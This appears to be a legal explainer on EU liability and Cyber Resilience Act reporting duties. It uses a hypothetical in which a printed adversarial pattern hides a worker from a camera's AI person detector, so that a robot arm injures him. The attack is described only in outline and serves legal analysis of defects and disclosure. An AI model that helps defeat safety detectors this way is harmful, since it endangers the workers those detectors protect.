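For vehicles and medical devices, the company that seeks approval also answers for its suppliers' parts. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to show how it manages security risks from suppliers, and to report to the approval authority at least once a year on the attacks it has monitored. In the United States, a company that wants approval for a connected medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. A heart monitor maker must therefore include an AI supplier's component in its bill of materials.

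### An injury in the robot cell

Suppose a factory buys one of the invented cameras in January 2027, with the supplier's detector and a light curtain. An employee prints a pattern that hides people from the detector and puts it on a colleague's jacket without telling him, hoping the arm will slow less often. In March, somebody presses the curtain's reset button while the colleague is still in the cell. The camera reports that the cell is empty, and the arm crushes his hand.

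The new liability rules apply because the manufacturer sold this unit after 9 December 2026. The worker can claim against the camera maker if the camera was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. His case is helped because the manufacturer knew that patterns could hide people, and it could have limited the arm's speed. The manufacturer could reply that no detector resists every pattern and that it had instructed the factory to check the cell before pressing the button. The outcome would depend on what the manufacturer had promised and tested, and on how easily it could have prevented the injury.

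If the camera was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce the worker's compensation by blaming the employee who made the pattern. But a court could reduce or refuse compensation if the worker had knowingly put on the jacket to keep the arm moving fast.

The worker can also claim against the model supplier if a defect in the detector made the camera defective. The supplier's best defence would be that the camera's design was at fault, because the camera maker relied on the detector where nothing else protected a worker. The contract could decide this dispute. The camera maker would find it hard to blame the supplier if the supplier had stated in writing that it had not tested the detector against printed patterns. The supplier's defence would be much weaker if it had promised that patterns would hide fewer than 1% of people.

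When both companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. A small software supplier may have agreed with the camera maker in advance that the maker will not try to recover its costs from the supplier. This helps a start-up sell its model, but it leaves the camera maker paying for the detector's failures.

The factory's responsibility depends mainly on national workplace safety law, because it is not the camera's manufacturer. A court or an insurer would probably examine whether the factory trained staff to check the cell and whether supervisors tolerated attempts to keep the arm running fast.

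The signed statement of remaining risk would be important evidence, proving both that the manufacturer knew a premature reset could injure somebody and that it had investigated the danger and taken precautions. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a documented risk assessment for cameras sold from 11 December 2027, so a company tempted to write nothing down could not lawfully do so.

### Does a successful evasion have to be reported?

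The duty to report already applies to the hypothetical camera. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. The report goes to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a common online platform. It is unclear whether this duty covers a jacket that hides a worker, because the Act can be read in two ways.

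On the broad reading, the manufacturer has to report it. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a detector that overlooks certain patterns is susceptible in the ordinary sense. The preamble also lists adversarial attacks among "AI specific vulnerabilities". Article 15 of the AI Act supports this reading too, because its cybersecurity paragraph covers misleading inputs.

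On the narrow reading, the incident need not be reported. The preamble describes active exploitation as a security breach in which a malicious actor uses a flaw, and gives the example of a weakness in how a product identifies and authenticates users. The employee with the pattern did not bypass a password or change any data. The camera processed a genuine picture with approved software and produced the wrong result. The passage about adversarial attacks concerns the risk assessment for high-risk AI, not reporting, and the Act treats robustness separately from cybersecurity. The broad reading might also go too far, because taping over a lens exploits a weakness too, and few people would expect that to be reported to a national response team.

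The broad reading is somewhat stronger for the patterned jacket, because the definition is part of the binding text, whereas the preamble only helps to interpret it. The tape is a weaker objection than it seems. Any camera fails when somebody covers its lens, but a pattern that defeats one model can work against thousands of identical devices, and their owners could be warned through a report. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

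Even on the broad reading, the duty does not apply if the pattern was on an ordinary jacket that happened to confuse the detector, because no malicious actor was involved. Researchers who test the camera in good faith and tell the manufacturer do not trigger the duty either. The employee who only wanted the arm to run faster is a borderline case, since he deliberately defeated a safety function but may not have wanted to hurt anyone.

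A manufacturer has to report a flaw in a supplier's component only if attackers can exploit it, and have done so, in the manufacturer's own product, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. If a pattern fooled the same detector in another company's camera, the maker of the invented camera would not have to report that, but it would still have to deal with the weakness in its own product and inform the supplier.

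A manufacturer that is unsure how to classify an event can report it voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* recommends considering this. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase liability. But if a court later decides that the report was compulsory, a manufacturer that reported late would still have missed the deadline, so the camera maker should keep to the compulsory timetable.

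According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the time limit starts when an initial assessment has established with sufficient certainty that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability. For example, if engineers replay the pictures from the accident and establish this at 3 p.m. on a Wednesday, the time limit starts then.

| Step | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | Thursday, 3 p.m. |
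| Fuller notification | 72 hours | Saturday, 3 p.m. |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Two weeks after the manufacturer offers factories an update that slows the arm |

The final report may therefore be due months before the retrained detector is ready. When the reporting platform opened in September 2026, it did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so the company needs its own record of the assessment. Authorities can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the later deadlines still apply to them.

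The Act's second category is severe incidents, which have the same first two deadlines and a final report due one month after the fuller notification. An attack that manipulated the manufacturer's updates would clearly be a severe incident. The jacket might also qualify because it impaired an important function, although the preamble connects severe incidents with attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance.

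The duty to report also continues after support has ended. If a factory tells the manufacturer about an exploited vulnerability in an old product, the manufacturer must report it, but it doesn't have to search its old products for such vulnerabilities.

If the duty applies, the manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do. A warning with a photograph of the jacket would help factories recognise the pattern, but it would also show other employees what to print. The manufacturer could instead immediately tell every factory to run the arm slowly after a reset, and describe the pattern in detail only to the authorities and the model supplier until the new detector is ready.
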